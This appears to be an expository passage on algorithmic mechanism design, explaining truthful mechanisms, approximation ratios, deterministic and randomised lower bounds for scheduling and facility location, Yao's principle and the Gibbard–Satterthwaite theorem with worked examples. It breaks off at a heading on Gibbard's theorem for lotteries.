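# Deterministic and randomised lower bounds for strategyproof mechanisms

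## Mechanisms, truthful reporting and the approximation ratio

Mechanism design, a part of economics and game theory, studies rules for making collective decisions when the relevant facts are private. A town choosing a site for a library needs to know where the users live, and a seller needs to know what buyers would pay. The people asked have a stake in the result, so they may not answer truthfully. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns their answers into an outcome and, in some problems, payments. It is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever gain by answering falsely. For many goals, every strategyproof mechanism sometimes misses the best outcome. A *lower bound* is a proven minimum on how far short every such mechanism must fall in its worst case, and its size can depend on whether the mechanisms may use randomness.

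Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, point out that economists have mostly judged such rules by properties that a rule either has or lacks. The usual example is Pareto efficiency, which means that no other outcome would be better for somebody and worse for nobody. Nisan and Ronen (2001), in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, had the Internet in mind, where the computers that share a job belong to different owners, who will not follow instructions against their own interest. They brought the approximation ratio from computer science. It measures how far a rule falls short of the optimum, and the lower bounds are bounds on this ratio.

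### Types, reports and utility

Let there be $n$ agents. Agent $i$ has private information $t_i$, the agent's *type*. In an auction, the type is the most the bidder would pay. For the library it is a home address, and in a scheduling problem it is the time the agent's machine needs for each task. Each agent submits a *report* $b_i$, which may be false. The mechanism uses the list $b$ of all reports to compute an outcome $f(b)$ and, where money is available, a payment $p_i(b)$ from each agent, which is negative if the agent receives money.

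Each agent tries to maximise its *utility*. With payments, utility is the value of the outcome to the agent minus the payment. A buyer who values a painting at 10 and pays 7 has a utility of 3. The owner of a machine who receives 12 for work that costs 9 also has a utility of 3. Without payments, utility depends only on the outcome. In the library example, it is minus the distance from the agent's home to the library.

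Write $b_{-i}$ for everybody's reports except agent $i$'s, and $v_i(t_i, o)$ for the value of outcome $o$ to agent $i$ with true type $t_i$. A mechanism is truthful if

$$v_i(t_i, f(t_i, b_{-i})) - p_i(t_i, b_{-i}) \;\ge\; v_i(t_i, f(b_i, b_{-i})) - p_i(b_i, b_{-i})$$

for every agent $i$, every true type $t_i$, every misreport $b_i$ and every $b_{-i}$. The left side is the utility from honesty and the right side the utility from the lie. The true type stays in the value term on both sides, because a lie can change the outcome but not what the agent cares about. Where there is no money the payment terms drop out. People who work on problems without payments usually say "strategyproof" and people who work with payments say "truthful", but the property is the same.

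The last "for every" is the most demanding because honesty must be best even when the other agents lie or report nonsense. Agents therefore need no beliefs about each other. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, notes that economists usually require only that honesty be best on average, given shared beliefs about how the others' types are distributed. An impossibility result under the strict definition leaves open what mechanisms that meet only this weaker condition can do.

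A lower bound for truthful mechanisms also applies to procedures that never ask for types, such as an auction in several rounds, provided each agent has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. This follows from the *revelation principle*. A designer can replace any such procedure with a mechanism that asks agents for their types and plays their best strategies for them. The outcome is the same, and agents have no reason to lie, because a lie could never make the mechanism play a better strategy for them.

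### The second-price auction

A seller has one painting and wants it to go to the person who values it most. Anna values it at 10, Ben at 7 and Carla at 4. If the highest bidder gets the painting for free, all three will exaggerate their values. If the winner pays her own bid, Anna gains nothing by bidding 10 and would rather bid just above 7, which requires her to guess Ben's bid.

In his 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, Vickrey proposed that the highest bidder win but pay the second-highest bid. If all three bid honestly, Anna wins, pays 7 and has a utility of 3, while Ben and Carla have 0.

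Anna cannot do better by changing her bid. Any bid above 7 wins at the same price, since the price is Ben's bid, and a bid below 7 loses her the painting and the gain of 3. Ben can win only by bidding above Anna's 10, and then he would pay 10 for something worth 7 to him. Carla would do worse still by outbidding Anna, since she would pay 10 for something worth 4 to her.

Whatever the other bids are, Anna can either win and pay the highest of them or lose and pay nothing. Her own bid determines which of these happens but cannot change the prices, and an honest bid gives her the option she would have chosen herself. Nisan proves that all truthful mechanisms work like this. With the others' reports held fixed, each outcome has a price that does not depend on the agent's own report, and the mechanism selects the outcome that is best for the agent at those prices.

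The auction would not be truthful if the winner paid the third-highest bid instead of the second. Ben could then bid 11, beat Anna, pay Carla's 4 and gain 3. Vickrey considered this variant and found that it pushes bidders to bid above their values. He also assumed that bidders do not collude. Under the second-price rule, if Ben agreed to stay at home, Anna would pay 4 instead of 7. Truthfulness does not rule this out, because it covers only lies by one agent at a time.

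### When the optimum survives and when it does not

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price idea from one painting to any set of outcomes. It picks the outcome with the largest sum of reported values. It then charges each agent the loss its presence causes the others, which is the highest total they could have reached without it minus the total they get in the chosen outcome. An agent's utility is therefore everyone's total value minus an amount the agent cannot influence, so the agent can do no better than report truthfully and let the mechanism maximise the true total.

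In the auction, Ben and Carla could have reached a total of 7 without Anna but get 0 with her, so she pays the difference of 7. According to Milgrom (2012), in *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves Mechanisms*, Vickrey analysed the buying and selling of goods, while Clarke (1971) and Groves (1973) studied public projects such as a bridge.

So if the goal is to maximise the sum of utilities and payments are allowed, a mechanism can be truthful and still optimal. Truthfulness is harder to combine with other goals. Suppose that three machines have to process three tasks, and the aim is to minimise the *makespan*, the time at which the last machine finishes. Machine A needs 10 minutes per task, and machines B and C need 11. Giving each machine one task results in a makespan of 11 minutes. VCG minimises the total working time instead, so it gives all three tasks to A, and the makespan is 30 minutes.

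Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023), in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*, recall that when each machine has its own private time for each task, no truthful mechanism produces the best schedule on every input, whatever payments it uses. A theorem by Roberts, which Nisan presents, gives some idea of why. If agents may hold any values over three or more outcomes, and each outcome can occur, then every truthful rule maximises a weighted sum of the agents' values, possibly with a fixed bonus for some outcomes. The theorem does not apply directly to scheduling, where an owner cares only about the tasks on their own machine. Truthful mechanisms have far more freedom when a single private number determines each agent's values. For example, if the machines differ only in overall speed, a truthful mechanism can achieve the optimal makespan exactly. The difficulty arises when each agent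 has several private numbers and the goal is not a sum.

Without payments, a strategyproof mechanism can be unable to reach the optimum even in very simple problems. Procaccia and Tennenholtz study where to place a library on a street when each agent wants it close to home. To make the longest distance from any home to the library as short as possible, the town should build halfway between the two outermost homes. With agents at 0 and 1, the library goes to 1/2. But if the agent at 1 claims to live at 2, the library moves to 1, where that agent actually lives.

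Payments can remove this incentive to lie. Suppose each agent pays the distance between the best location with the agent's report and the best location without it. The agent at 1 then walks 1/2 and pays 1/2 if honest. After claiming to live at 2, the same agent walks 0 and pays 1, so the total is 1 either way. If the town instead wants to minimise the sum of distances, it can do so without payments by building the library at the median home. An agent who lives to the right of the median can move it only by claiming to live to its left, which moves the library further away.

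### The approximation ratio

The *approximation ratio* measures how far a truthful mechanism can fall short of the optimum. For a minimisation problem, it is the mechanism's cost divided by the optimal cost on the same input, taken at the input where this fraction is largest. For a maximisation problem, the fraction is the optimal value divided by the mechanism's value. A ratio of 1 means the mechanism is always optimal, and larger ratios are worse. Some papers use the reciprocal for maximisation, which is at most 1. If the mechanism is randomised, its expected cost or value is used.

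For minimisation, the three-machine example gives a ratio of about 2.73, since VCG's makespan was 30 and the optimum was 11. If B and C need 10.01 minutes instead of 11, the ratio rises to about 2.997. With three machines it can never exceed 3, by a short argument from Nisan and Ronen. VCG sends each task to its fastest machine, which minimises the total work $W$, and no machine is busy for longer than $W$. Any schedule has at least $W$ of work spread over $n$ machines, so its busiest machine works for at least $W/n$. VCG's ratio is therefore at most $n$, and inputs like the one above bring it arbitrarily close to $n$.

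For maximisation, consider a seller who always gives the painting to Ben for free. This rule is truthful because the bids have no effect. With values of 10, 7 and 4, it achieves 7 and the optimum is 10, a factor of 10/7, or about 1.43. But the approximation ratio depends on the worst input. If Anna's value is 100 and Ben's is 1, the factor is 100, and it grows without limit as Anna's value rises, so the rule's approximation ratio is infinite.

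### What a lower bound means

A mechanism is deterministic if the reports alone determine the outcome, with no randomness. "No deterministic strategyproof mechanism has a ratio below 2" means that for each such mechanism there is an input on which the ratio is at least 2, or there are inputs on which it comes arbitrarily close to 2. The second case arises in Nisan and Ronen's proof that no deterministic truthful scheduling mechanism achieves a ratio $c$ for any $c < 2$. Their inputs contain tasks with a tiny processing time ε, and the ratio approaches 2 as ε shrinks.

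The bad input may differ between mechanisms, and usually has to, because a mechanism can be optimal on one input and bad on another. For example, the rule "build the library at 1/2, whatever people report" is strategyproof because it ignores the reports, and it is optimal for agents at 0 and 1. If both agents are at 3, however, the best location has cost 0 and the rule has cost 2.5. *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) states the usual convention for an optimum of zero: the ratio is 1 if the mechanism's cost is also zero, and infinite otherwise. The rule therefore has an infinite ratio.

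A bad result for one particular mechanism is a much weaker finding than a lower bound. Suppose that the town always builds at the leftmost home. This rule is strategyproof, and on the inputs 0 and 1 the longest distance is 1 where 1/2 was possible. The library never stands outside the stretch between the outermost homes, so the longest distance is never more than twice the optimum, and the rule's ratio is exactly 2. This proves an *upper bound*, meaning that a ratio of 2 is achievable, but it does not show that a cleverer rule could not reach 1.5. A separate theorem by Procaccia and Tennenholtz shows that no deterministic strategyproof rule can. Checking rules one by one would not work, so the proof starts from an arbitrary rule and assumes only that it is strategyproof. It uses that property to link the rule's behaviour on two inputs, so that doing well on the first forces a bad result on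 the second.

When the upper and lower bounds meet, the best possible ratio is known. They meet at 2 for the library, and they met at 2 from the start for scheduling on two machines. For ten machines, Nisan and Ronen had a mechanism with ratio 10 and a proof that no deterministic truthful mechanism has a ratio below 2, so the best ratio could have been anywhere from 2 to 10. They conjectured that it was $n$ for $n$ machines. Christodoulou and colleagues proved this in 2023, so no deterministic truthful mechanism has a better worst-case ratio than VCG.

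That result covers only the worst case. Christodoulou and colleagues cite an analysis by Giannakopoulos and Kyropoulou showing that VCG's ratio grows only on the order of $\log n / \log\log n$ when processing times are random and satisfy certain independence and symmetry conditions.

The lower bounds for truthful mechanisms also hold when computation is unlimited. As Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026) put it in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*, the bounds measure the loss from truthfulness alone. Computational hardness is a separate obstacle. Nisan and Ronen mention that finding a schedule within a factor of less than 3/2 of the optimum is NP-hard, and this applies whether or not the machines report truthfully.

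However, a lower bound applies only to the class of mechanisms in its statement. In the library example, no deterministic strategyproof rule without payments can guarantee a ratio below 2. If the town can charge people as described above, the ratio drops to 1. The theorem also doesn't cover randomised rules. A lottery over locations might do better than 2, and a lower bound for lotteries needs its own proof.

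## Why a bound against randomised mechanisms is the stronger claim

To prove a lower bound for lotteries, one must first define what it means for a lottery to be truthful. The two standard definitions differ in what an agent may know about the coin tosses.

A mechanism is *universally truthful* if it is a lottery over deterministic truthful mechanisms. The designer draws one of them without looking at the reports and then runs it. Lying does not pay even for an agent who knows which one the designer drew. A mechanism is *truthful in expectation* if no agent can raise its expected utility by lying, whatever the others report:

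$$\mathbb{E}\big[v_i(t_i, f(t_i, b_{-i})) - p_i(t_i, b_{-i})\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[v_i(t_i, f(b_i, b_{-i})) - p_i(b_i, b_{-i})\big]$$

The expectation covers only the mechanism's own coin tosses, so agents still need no beliefs about each other.

Suppose a seller has one painting and one buyer, who reports a value $b$ between 0 and 10. The buyer always gets the painting. The seller tosses a fair coin, and the buyer pays $b$ on heads and $10 - b$ on tails. The expected payment is $b/2 + (10-b)/2 = 5$ whatever the report, so lying cannot raise the buyer's expected utility and the mechanism is truthful in expectation. But a buyer who knew the coin had landed heads could pay nothing by reporting 0, and one who knew it had landed tails could do so by reporting 10. The mechanism is not universally truthful, because neither "pay $b$" nor "pay $10 - b$" is a truthful rule.

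Even if the coin stays secret, some buyers will lie. A buyer who values the painting at 8 and reports 8 pays either 8 or 2. If the same buyer reports 5, the payment is always 5, which anyone who dislikes risk will prefer. Mu'alem and Schapira (2015) point out in *Setting Lower Bounds on Truthfulness* that truthfulness in expectation gives agents a reason to be honest only if they are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average payoff, and don't know how the coins will fall. Universal truthfulness needs neither condition.

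In this example the seller could charge 5 without using a coin, which gives a risk-neutral buyer the same deal. Such a replacement does not always exist. *Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy* (2010) covers single-item auctions in which no bidder risks a loss. With two bidders, every mechanism that is truthful in expectation has a universally truthful counterpart with the same winning probabilities and expected prices, but with three bidders who each have three possible values, some mechanisms have no such counterpart.

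### Wider classes have lower ratios

A deterministic truthful mechanism is a lottery with only one ticket, so it is universally truthful. A universally truthful mechanism is also truthful in expectation, because an inequality that holds for every result of the coin tosses holds for their average. The three classes are therefore nested:

$$\text{deterministic} \;\subseteq\; \text{universally truthful} \;\subseteq\; \text{truthful in expectation}$$

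Write $r_{\text{det}}$, $r_{\text{univ}}$ and $r_{\text{exp}}$ for the best approximation ratio in each class. A designer with more mechanisms to choose from can always keep the old choice, so the best ratio can only fall as the class grows:

$$r_{\text{exp}} \;\le\; r_{\text{univ}} \;\le\; r_{\text{det}}$$

A bound against randomised mechanisms is stronger in the sense that it rules out more mechanisms. If $r_{\text{exp}} \ge 1.5$, then the other two ratios are also at least 1.5, whereas $r_{\text{det}} \ge 2$ implies nothing about lotteries.

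A lower bound that also covers randomised mechanisms is often numerically smaller than one for deterministic mechanisms alone. For scheduling on $n$ machines, the deterministic bound is $n$, while *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of $(n+1)/2$ for mechanisms that are truthful in expectation. With ten machines, the bounds are 10 and 5.5. Neither theorem implies the other, because the 5.5 bound covers more mechanisms but is much weaker than 10 for deterministic ones. The randomised theorem makes the deterministic one redundant only when the two bounds are equal.

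The deterministic and randomised ratios can be much further apart. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Ron and Schoepflin, 2025) studies auctions under a stricter condition than truthfulness. Each time a bidder has to act, the worst result of following the honest strategy must be at least as good as the best result of departing from it. If $n$ bidders compete for $m$ items and each bidder's value for a set is the sum of the item values, no deterministic mechanism of this kind has a ratio below the smaller of $m$ and $n$. Ron and Schoepflin found a lottery over such mechanisms with a ratio of 4 for any number of items and bidders. They also proved a lower bound of 8/7 for lotteries, so the best ratio for lotteries is between 8/7 and 4.

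Randomisation is one way to widen the class of mechanisms. Another is to require only that honesty be best on average over the other agents' types. For deterministic scheduling mechanisms under this weaker condition, Mu'alem and Schapira constructed a distribution of processing times for which every such mechanism has an expected makespan at least 1.2 times the expected optimum. Neither this class nor the class of lotteries that are truthful in expectation contains the other, so a bound for one does not cover the other.

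### Why the deterministic proof fails against a lottery

Many deterministic lower bounds use the same adversary argument. The prover starts from an input with two equally good outcomes and looks at which one the mechanism picks. The prover then changes the input in a way that makes the other outcome clearly better while truthfulness prevents the mechanism from switching.

Mu'alem and Schapira do this with two machines and three tasks. The processing times are:

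| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Machine B | 100 | 1 | 1 |

Any reasonable schedule gives task 1 to A and task 2 to B. Task 3 can go to either machine, for a makespan of 2. Suppose the mechanism gives it to B. The adversary then lowers A's time for task 1 to 0 and raises A's time for task 3 slightly, to $1 + \varepsilon$. The best schedule now gives tasks 1 and 3 to A and has a makespan of $1 + \varepsilon$. Every other schedule takes at least 2.

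A truthful mechanism cannot make this switch. While B's report stays the same, the payment to A depends only on which tasks A receives. Let $p$ be the payment for task 1 alone and $p'$ the payment for tasks 1 and 3 together. At the original times A received only task 1, so $p - 1 \ge p' - 2$, or $p' - p \le 1$. To receive both tasks after the change, A would need $p' - (1 + \varepsilon) \ge p$, or $p' - p \ge 1 + \varepsilon$. These inequalities contradict each other, so the makespan stays at 2 or more and the ratio is at least $2/(1+\varepsilon)$, which approaches 2 as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. If the mechanism had given task 3 to A at the start, the adversary would have made the same change to B's times.

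Against a randomised mechanism, the adversary must choose the new input knowing only the probability of each outcome. If a fair coin decides which machine gets task 3, then whichever machine's times the adversary changes, the task is on the right machine half of the time.

Call the input with A's times changed X and the input with B's times changed Y. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, these are the best ratios that truthfulness allows:

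| | Input X | Input Y | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that gives A the tied task | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rule that gives B the tied task | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fair coin between the two rules | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 |

Each rule alone has a ratio of 2, and an even mixture has 3/2. The table covers only two inputs, but a real mechanism must handle all of them. According to Mu'alem and Schapira, the best known universally truthful mechanism for two machines has a ratio of about 1.586.

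The mixture has a ratio of 3/2 because the goal is to minimise makespan. If the goal were to maximise a value, a ratio of 2 would mean getting half of the optimum. The mixture would get the whole optimum half of the time and half of it otherwise, for an average of 3/4 and a ratio of 4/3.

This difference between costs and values can be very large. A seller who always gives a painting to the same buyer, whether Anna, Ben or Carla, has an infinite ratio. A seller who draws one of the three at random gets at least a third of the highest value on average, so the ratio is at most 3. With costs, an unlucky draw can be arbitrarily expensive. *Complexity of Auctions with Interdependence* (Loiseau, Mauras and Xu, 2026) gives the example of two contractors who would renovate a house at a cost of 1 and 10. Choosing by coin toss costs 5.5 on average, and the ratio grows without limit as the second contractor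 becomes more expensive. Anastasiadis and colleagues make the general point about costs in their paper on universally truthful scheduling, where they note that a lottery has an infinite ratio if it has any fixed chance of drawing a rule with an infinite ratio.

### Yao's principle

The fair coin achieves 3/2 on inputs X and Y, but another lottery might do better. There are infinitely many lotteries, so we can't check each one. Yao's principle reduces the question to one about deterministic rules. For any distribution of inputs the adversary chooses, a lottery over deterministic rules does no better on its worst input than the best deterministic rule does on average over that distribution.

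The proof takes one line. Let the lottery pick the deterministic rule $D$ with probability $q(D)$, let the adversary pick the input $x$ with probability $w(x)$, and let $r(D, x)$ be the ratio of rule $D$ on input $x$. Then

$$\max_x \sum_D q(D)\, r(D,x) \;\ge\; \sum_x w(x) \sum_D q(D)\, r(D,x) \;=\; \sum_D q(D) \sum_x w(x)\, r(D,x) \;\ge\; \min_D \sum_x w(x)\, r(D,x)$$

The left end is the lottery's ratio on its worst input, which is at least any weighted average of its ratios over inputs. This gives the first step. The equality only changes the order of summation. The last step holds because an average over rules is at least the smallest value among them.

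In the example, if the adversary chooses X or Y with probability 1/2 each, both rules have an average ratio of $(1 + 2)/2 = 3/2$. Every lottery over the two rules therefore has a ratio of at least 3/2 on X or on Y, so no such lottery does better than the fair coin.

The argument about payments assumed that task 1 goes to A and task 2 goes to B on the original, tied input, so a mechanism could escape it by allocating the tasks badly there. To extend the argument to every universally truthful scheduling mechanism, Mu'alem and Schapira let the adversary choose the tied input with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and raised the long processing time from 100 to $4/\varepsilon$. A bad allocation on the tied input then adds $\varepsilon \cdot 4/\varepsilon = 4$ to the mechanism's average makespan. With $n$ machines there are $n$ changed inputs, one for each machine, and a deterministic truthful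 mechanism can do well on at most one of them. Its average ratio is therefore at least $\frac{1}{n} \cdot 1 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) \cdot 2 = 2 - \frac{1}{n}$, which is the lower bound.

A lower bound needs only this direction of the principle, and any distribution gives a valid bound, though perhaps a weak one. Lecture notes from Northwestern University present the other direction as a zero-sum game, in which the adversary chooses a row of a table and the designer chooses a column. If the table is finite, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some distribution of inputs gives a bound exactly equal to the best ratio that a lottery can achieve.

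The table entries can be differences instead of ratios. In their paper on universally truthful mechanisms, Anastasiadis and colleagues use the mechanism's makespan minus $\beta$ times the optimal makespan, where $\beta$ is the bound they want to prove. If this difference averages at least 0 over the inputs for every deterministic truthful rule, then every lottery over these rules has an input on which its expected makespan is at least $\beta$ times the optimum. A version of this also works for maximisation, where averaging the ratios would give the wrong answer.

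They also had to handle lotteries over infinitely many rules. Their hard inputs need more tasks as the ratios allowed for the deterministic rules get worse, so the proof requires a common cap on the ratios of all the rules in the lottery, which an infinite lottery may not have. They therefore keep finitely many of the most likely rules, with a total probability of at least $1 - \delta$, and prove the bound $\beta$ for those. The full lottery then has a ratio of at least $\beta(1 - \delta) + \delta$, which approaches $\beta$ as $\delta$ shrinks. This covers lotteries over a finite or infinite list of rules but not continuous distributions, although they expect the result to extend to those.

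### Truthfulness in expectation: averaging the outcomes

The last step in the proof of Yao's principle takes a minimum over deterministic rules. The bound is useful only if these rules are truthful, since a rule that may ignore incentives can be optimal on every input. A universally truthful mechanism draws only truthful rules, but a mechanism that is truthful in expectation may draw rules like "pay $b$" and "pay $10 - b$", and its truthfulness implies nothing about either rule separately. For this reason, as Wang and colleagues note, a lower bound for universally truthful mechanisms doesn't automatically carry over to the wider class of mechanisms that are truthful in expectation.

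The way around this is to average over the coin tosses first. For each list of reports, the mechanism produces a lottery over outcomes and an expected payment from each agent. Treat the whole lottery as a single outcome. An agent's value for a lottery $P$ is the average

$$V_i(P) = \sum_{o} P(o)\, v_i(t_i, o)$$

Seen this way, the mechanism is deterministic, because the reports alone determine which lottery it produces. Truthfulness in expectation is then ordinary truthfulness with $V_i$ in place of $v_i$. The argument about payments therefore still holds, but its conclusion is about probabilities.

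Go back to the two machines. Let $q$ be the probability that A gets task 3 at the original times, and $q'$ the probability after the adversary has changed A's times. Let $P$ and $P'$ be the expected payments to A, and assume for simplicity that A always gets task 1. Honesty must be best for A in both situations:

$$P - 1 - q \;\ge\; P' - 1 - q' \qquad \text{and} \qquad P' - (1+\varepsilon)\,q' \;\ge\; P - (1+\varepsilon)\,q$$

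Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives $q' \le q$, so A cannot become more likely to get task 3 when that task becomes slower on A. One of the two machines gets the task with probability at most 1/2 at the start, and the adversary changes the times of that machine. On the new input, the good schedule occurs with probability at most 1/2, so the expected makespan is at least $\frac{1}{2} \cdot 1 + \frac{1}{2} \cdot 2 = \frac{3}{2}$. With $n$ machines, some machine gets the extra task with probability at most $1/n$, and the bound is again $2 - 1/n$, so the weaker requirement on the mechanism does not lower it. In the full proof, Mu'alem and Schapira allow A to miss task 1 with a tiny probability, which lets $q'$ exceed $q$ by at most $\varepsilon$.

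In scheduling, a machine's cost is the sum of its costs for the separate tasks, so its owner cares only about the probability of getting each task. Anastasiadis and colleagues use this to replace a lottery with a mechanism that splits tasks between machines, and so reach $(n+1)/2$. The averaging argument also covers draws from continuous distributions.

Designers use the same fact to build mechanisms. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026) studies how to divide goods among people whose value for a bundle is the sum of the values of its items. The method starts with a universally truthful mechanism, computes each person's probability of getting each item, and then finds a different lottery with the same probabilities that produces only fair divisions. The new mechanism is truthful in expectation because each person's expected value from any report is the same as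 before.

Averaging each item's allocation separately would not work for a bidder who wants two items only as a pair. A 50% chance of each item could mean getting both half of the time, or always getting exactly one, which is worthless to this bidder. In such problems the averaging argument has to track the whole lottery over outcomes.

### Incentives, communication and computing time

The bounds above apply to every truthful mechanism. Other impossibility results add a second restriction, and the choice of restriction matters because some of these results depend on unproved assumptions.

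When truthfulness is the only restriction, the bound is *unconditional*, meaning that no faster computer or better algorithm can beat it. Such bounds can exist only for goals that VCG does not achieve, so there are none when the goal is to maximise total value and payments are allowed.

VCG may be infeasible when agents can exchange only a limited number of bits with the mechanism, or when the mechanism can ask only a limited number of questions. Lower bounds in these settings are also unconditional, because they count messages and allow unlimited computation between them. In *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2009), Dobzinski and Dughmi study an auction of identical items in which a universally truthful mechanism with a ratio below 2 needs exponential communication. They also give a polynomial-time mechanism for this auction that is truthful in expectation and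 achieves a ratio as close to 1 as the designer likes. So a bound for universally truthful mechanisms can fail completely for the wider class of mechanisms that are truthful in expectation.

Limits on computing time, by contrast, are usually *conditional* on an assumption such as P ≠ NP, because nobody has proved that the relevant problems are hard. Loiseau and colleagues prove both a conditional and an unconditional bound for the same auction problem, in which a bidder's value may depend on what other bidders know. With four bidders, for any $\beta > 1$, it is NP-hard to tell whether some deterministic truthful rule is optimal on every input or whether every such rule has a ratio above $\beta$. This obstacle would disappear if P = NP. But they also show that if each of $n$ bidders has $k$ possible signals, working out the result for even one list of reports can take on the order of $k^n$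 questions about the bidders' values, and this bound would hold even if P = NP.

The conditional result also applies only to deterministic rules. Loiseau and colleagues can compute the best truthful-in-expectation rule in time polynomial in the size of the full table of values. Finding the best deterministic rule is hard because it must give each bidder a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and the problem becomes tractable once any probability in between is allowed.

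### When the deterministic bound is the relevant one

A randomised mechanism's ratio describes its average result. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the two scheduling rules gives a ratio of 3/2 on input X, because each run is equally likely to be optimal or to take twice as long as necessary. This may be fine for a computing centre that schedules jobs every hour, but a town that builds one library uses its mechanism only once, so its result could be worse than the average.

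Some lotteries come with a guarantee for every draw. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (Ma, Tao and Wang, 2026) gives a mechanism for dividing indivisible goods among $n$ people. A person's maximin share is the most they could secure by sorting the goods into $n$ bundles and receiving the worst one. The mechanism is truthful in expectation and always gives everybody at least a sixth of their maximin share.

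The relevant bound also depends on the agents' attitudes to risk. *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (2010) advises using truthfulness in expectation only if the bidders are known to be risk neutral. If the designer does not know how the agents feel about risk, universal truthfulness is the safer requirement because it makes honesty best for every result of the coin tosses. The relevant bound is then the one for universally truthful mechanisms.

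Participants in a randomised mechanism also have to trust that it was run as announced. Ron and Schoepflin concede that this can be difficult to verify and that lotteries may confuse people. They reply that under a universal guarantee nobody has to think about averages, because every rule the designer might draw gives agents good reason to be honest. They add that people already accept lotteries in sports drafts, housing programmes and the allocation of US green cards.

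Checking the rules themselves is easier for universally truthful mechanisms. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014) represents a mechanism for placing facilities such as the library as a list of decision trees, each with a probability. An outsider can check the trees one by one in polynomial time. At the time, it was unknown whether truthfulness in expectation could be checked efficiently. Neither kind of check would reveal whether the designer tossed the coins fairly.

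Conitzer (2015), in *Computing the optimal deterministic budget-balanced mechanism*, writes that a randomised mechanism would be unacceptable in many real applications. In those settings, the deterministic bound gives the loss that cannot be avoided, even if the bound for randomised mechanisms is smaller. Requiring a deterministic rule can also make the mechanism harder to design. With a fixed number of agents and an explicit list of types and outcomes, a designer can find the best randomised mechanism in polynomial time by linear programming. Finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard in many cases, even with no payments and only one agent who reports anything.

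## Voting over three or more options: from dictators to random dictators

Voting rules cannot use payments to discourage lying. As a result, almost no deterministic rules are strategyproof when there are three or more options.

Suppose a town will build a park, a pool or a theatre, and three residents vote.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | park | pool | theatre |
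| Ben | pool | theatre | park |
| Carla | theatre | pool | park |

Under *plurality*, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Here every option gets one vote. If ties go to the option that comes first alphabetically, the park, Carla's last choice, wins. If she votes for the pool instead, it wins by two votes to one, and she is better off.

The *Borda* rule uses the whole ranking. With $m$ options, each ballot gives $m-1$ points to its first choice, $m-2$ to its second, and so on down to 0. Voters can gain by lying here too. Suppose two voters rank park, pool, theatre and two others rank pool, park, theatre. The park and the pool have 6 points each, and the park wins the tie. If one of the pool's supporters moves the park to last place, the park drops to 5 points and the pool wins.

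### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that this problem extends beyond plurality and Borda, and Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved the same result. The theorem applies to deterministic rules that pick a single winner, where voters may submit any ranking without ties and at least three options can win. Every strategyproof rule of this kind has a *dictator*, a voter whose favourite among the options that can win always wins.

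The conditions matter. With two options, majority vote is strategyproof. If the town is choosing a spot for a library on a street and everyone wants it close to home, many rankings cannot occur, and building at the median home is strategyproof without a dictator. (Some lower bounds for placing several facilities nevertheless start from this theorem.)

The proof below starts with two voters and then adds more. *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2007) uses the same approach for lotteries. For simplicity, we assume that every option can win.

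Suppose option $x$ wins under a strategyproof rule, and one voter then changes their ballot without moving any option from below $x$ to above it. Then $x$ still wins. If some other option $y$ won instead, the voter must have ranked $y$ below $x$ originally, since otherwise they would have gained by submitting the new ballot. But then $y$ is also below $x$ on the new ballot, so a voter whose true ranking is the new one would gain by submitting the old one, which contradicts strategyproofness.

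It follows that an option wins if everybody ranks it first, because some set of ballots elects it and it keeps winning as each voter moves it to the top and reorders the rest. It also follows that $y$ cannot win if everybody ranks $x$ above $y$. If $y$ did win, it would still win after every voter moved $x$ to the top, but then $x$ has to win because everybody ranks it first.

Now let Anna rank $a$ first and $b$ second, while Ben ranks $b$ first and $a$ second. Both prefer $b$ to every remaining option, so $a$ or $b$ wins. Suppose $a$ wins. If Ben moves $a$ to last place, $b$ cannot win, because Ben would then have gained by lying, and no other option can win, because both voters still prefer $b$ to it. So $a$ still wins when Ben ranks it last. By the first step, $a$ then wins whenever Anna ranks it first, however Ben votes, and we say that Anna controls $a$. If $b$ had won at the start,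 the same argument would show that Ben controls $b$.

Take any other option $x$, and choose a $y$ that is neither $a$ nor $x$, which is possible because there are at least three options. Repeating the argument with $x$ and $y$ shows that either Anna controls $x$ or Ben controls $y$. Ben cannot control $y$, because if Anna ranked $a$ first and Ben ranked $y$ first, both options would have to win. So Anna controls every option and is a dictator.

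To add Carla, first let Anna and Ben always cast identical ballots. This gives a strategyproof rule for two voters, the pair and Carla, so one of them is the dictator. Suppose Carla is. If Anna and Ben disagreed and some $y$ other than Carla's favourite won, $y$ would still win after they both switched to the same ballot with $y$ on top, which contradicts Carla dictating when they agree. Suppose instead that the pair is the dictator. For each fixed ballot of Carla's, the rule is then a strategyproof rule for Anna and Ben, so one of them dictates. It must be the same person for all of Carla's ballots. Otherwise Carla could change whose favourite wins by changing her ballot, and for some rankings she would gain by lying. The same argument adds a fourth voter, and so on.

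### Gibbard's theorem for lotteries

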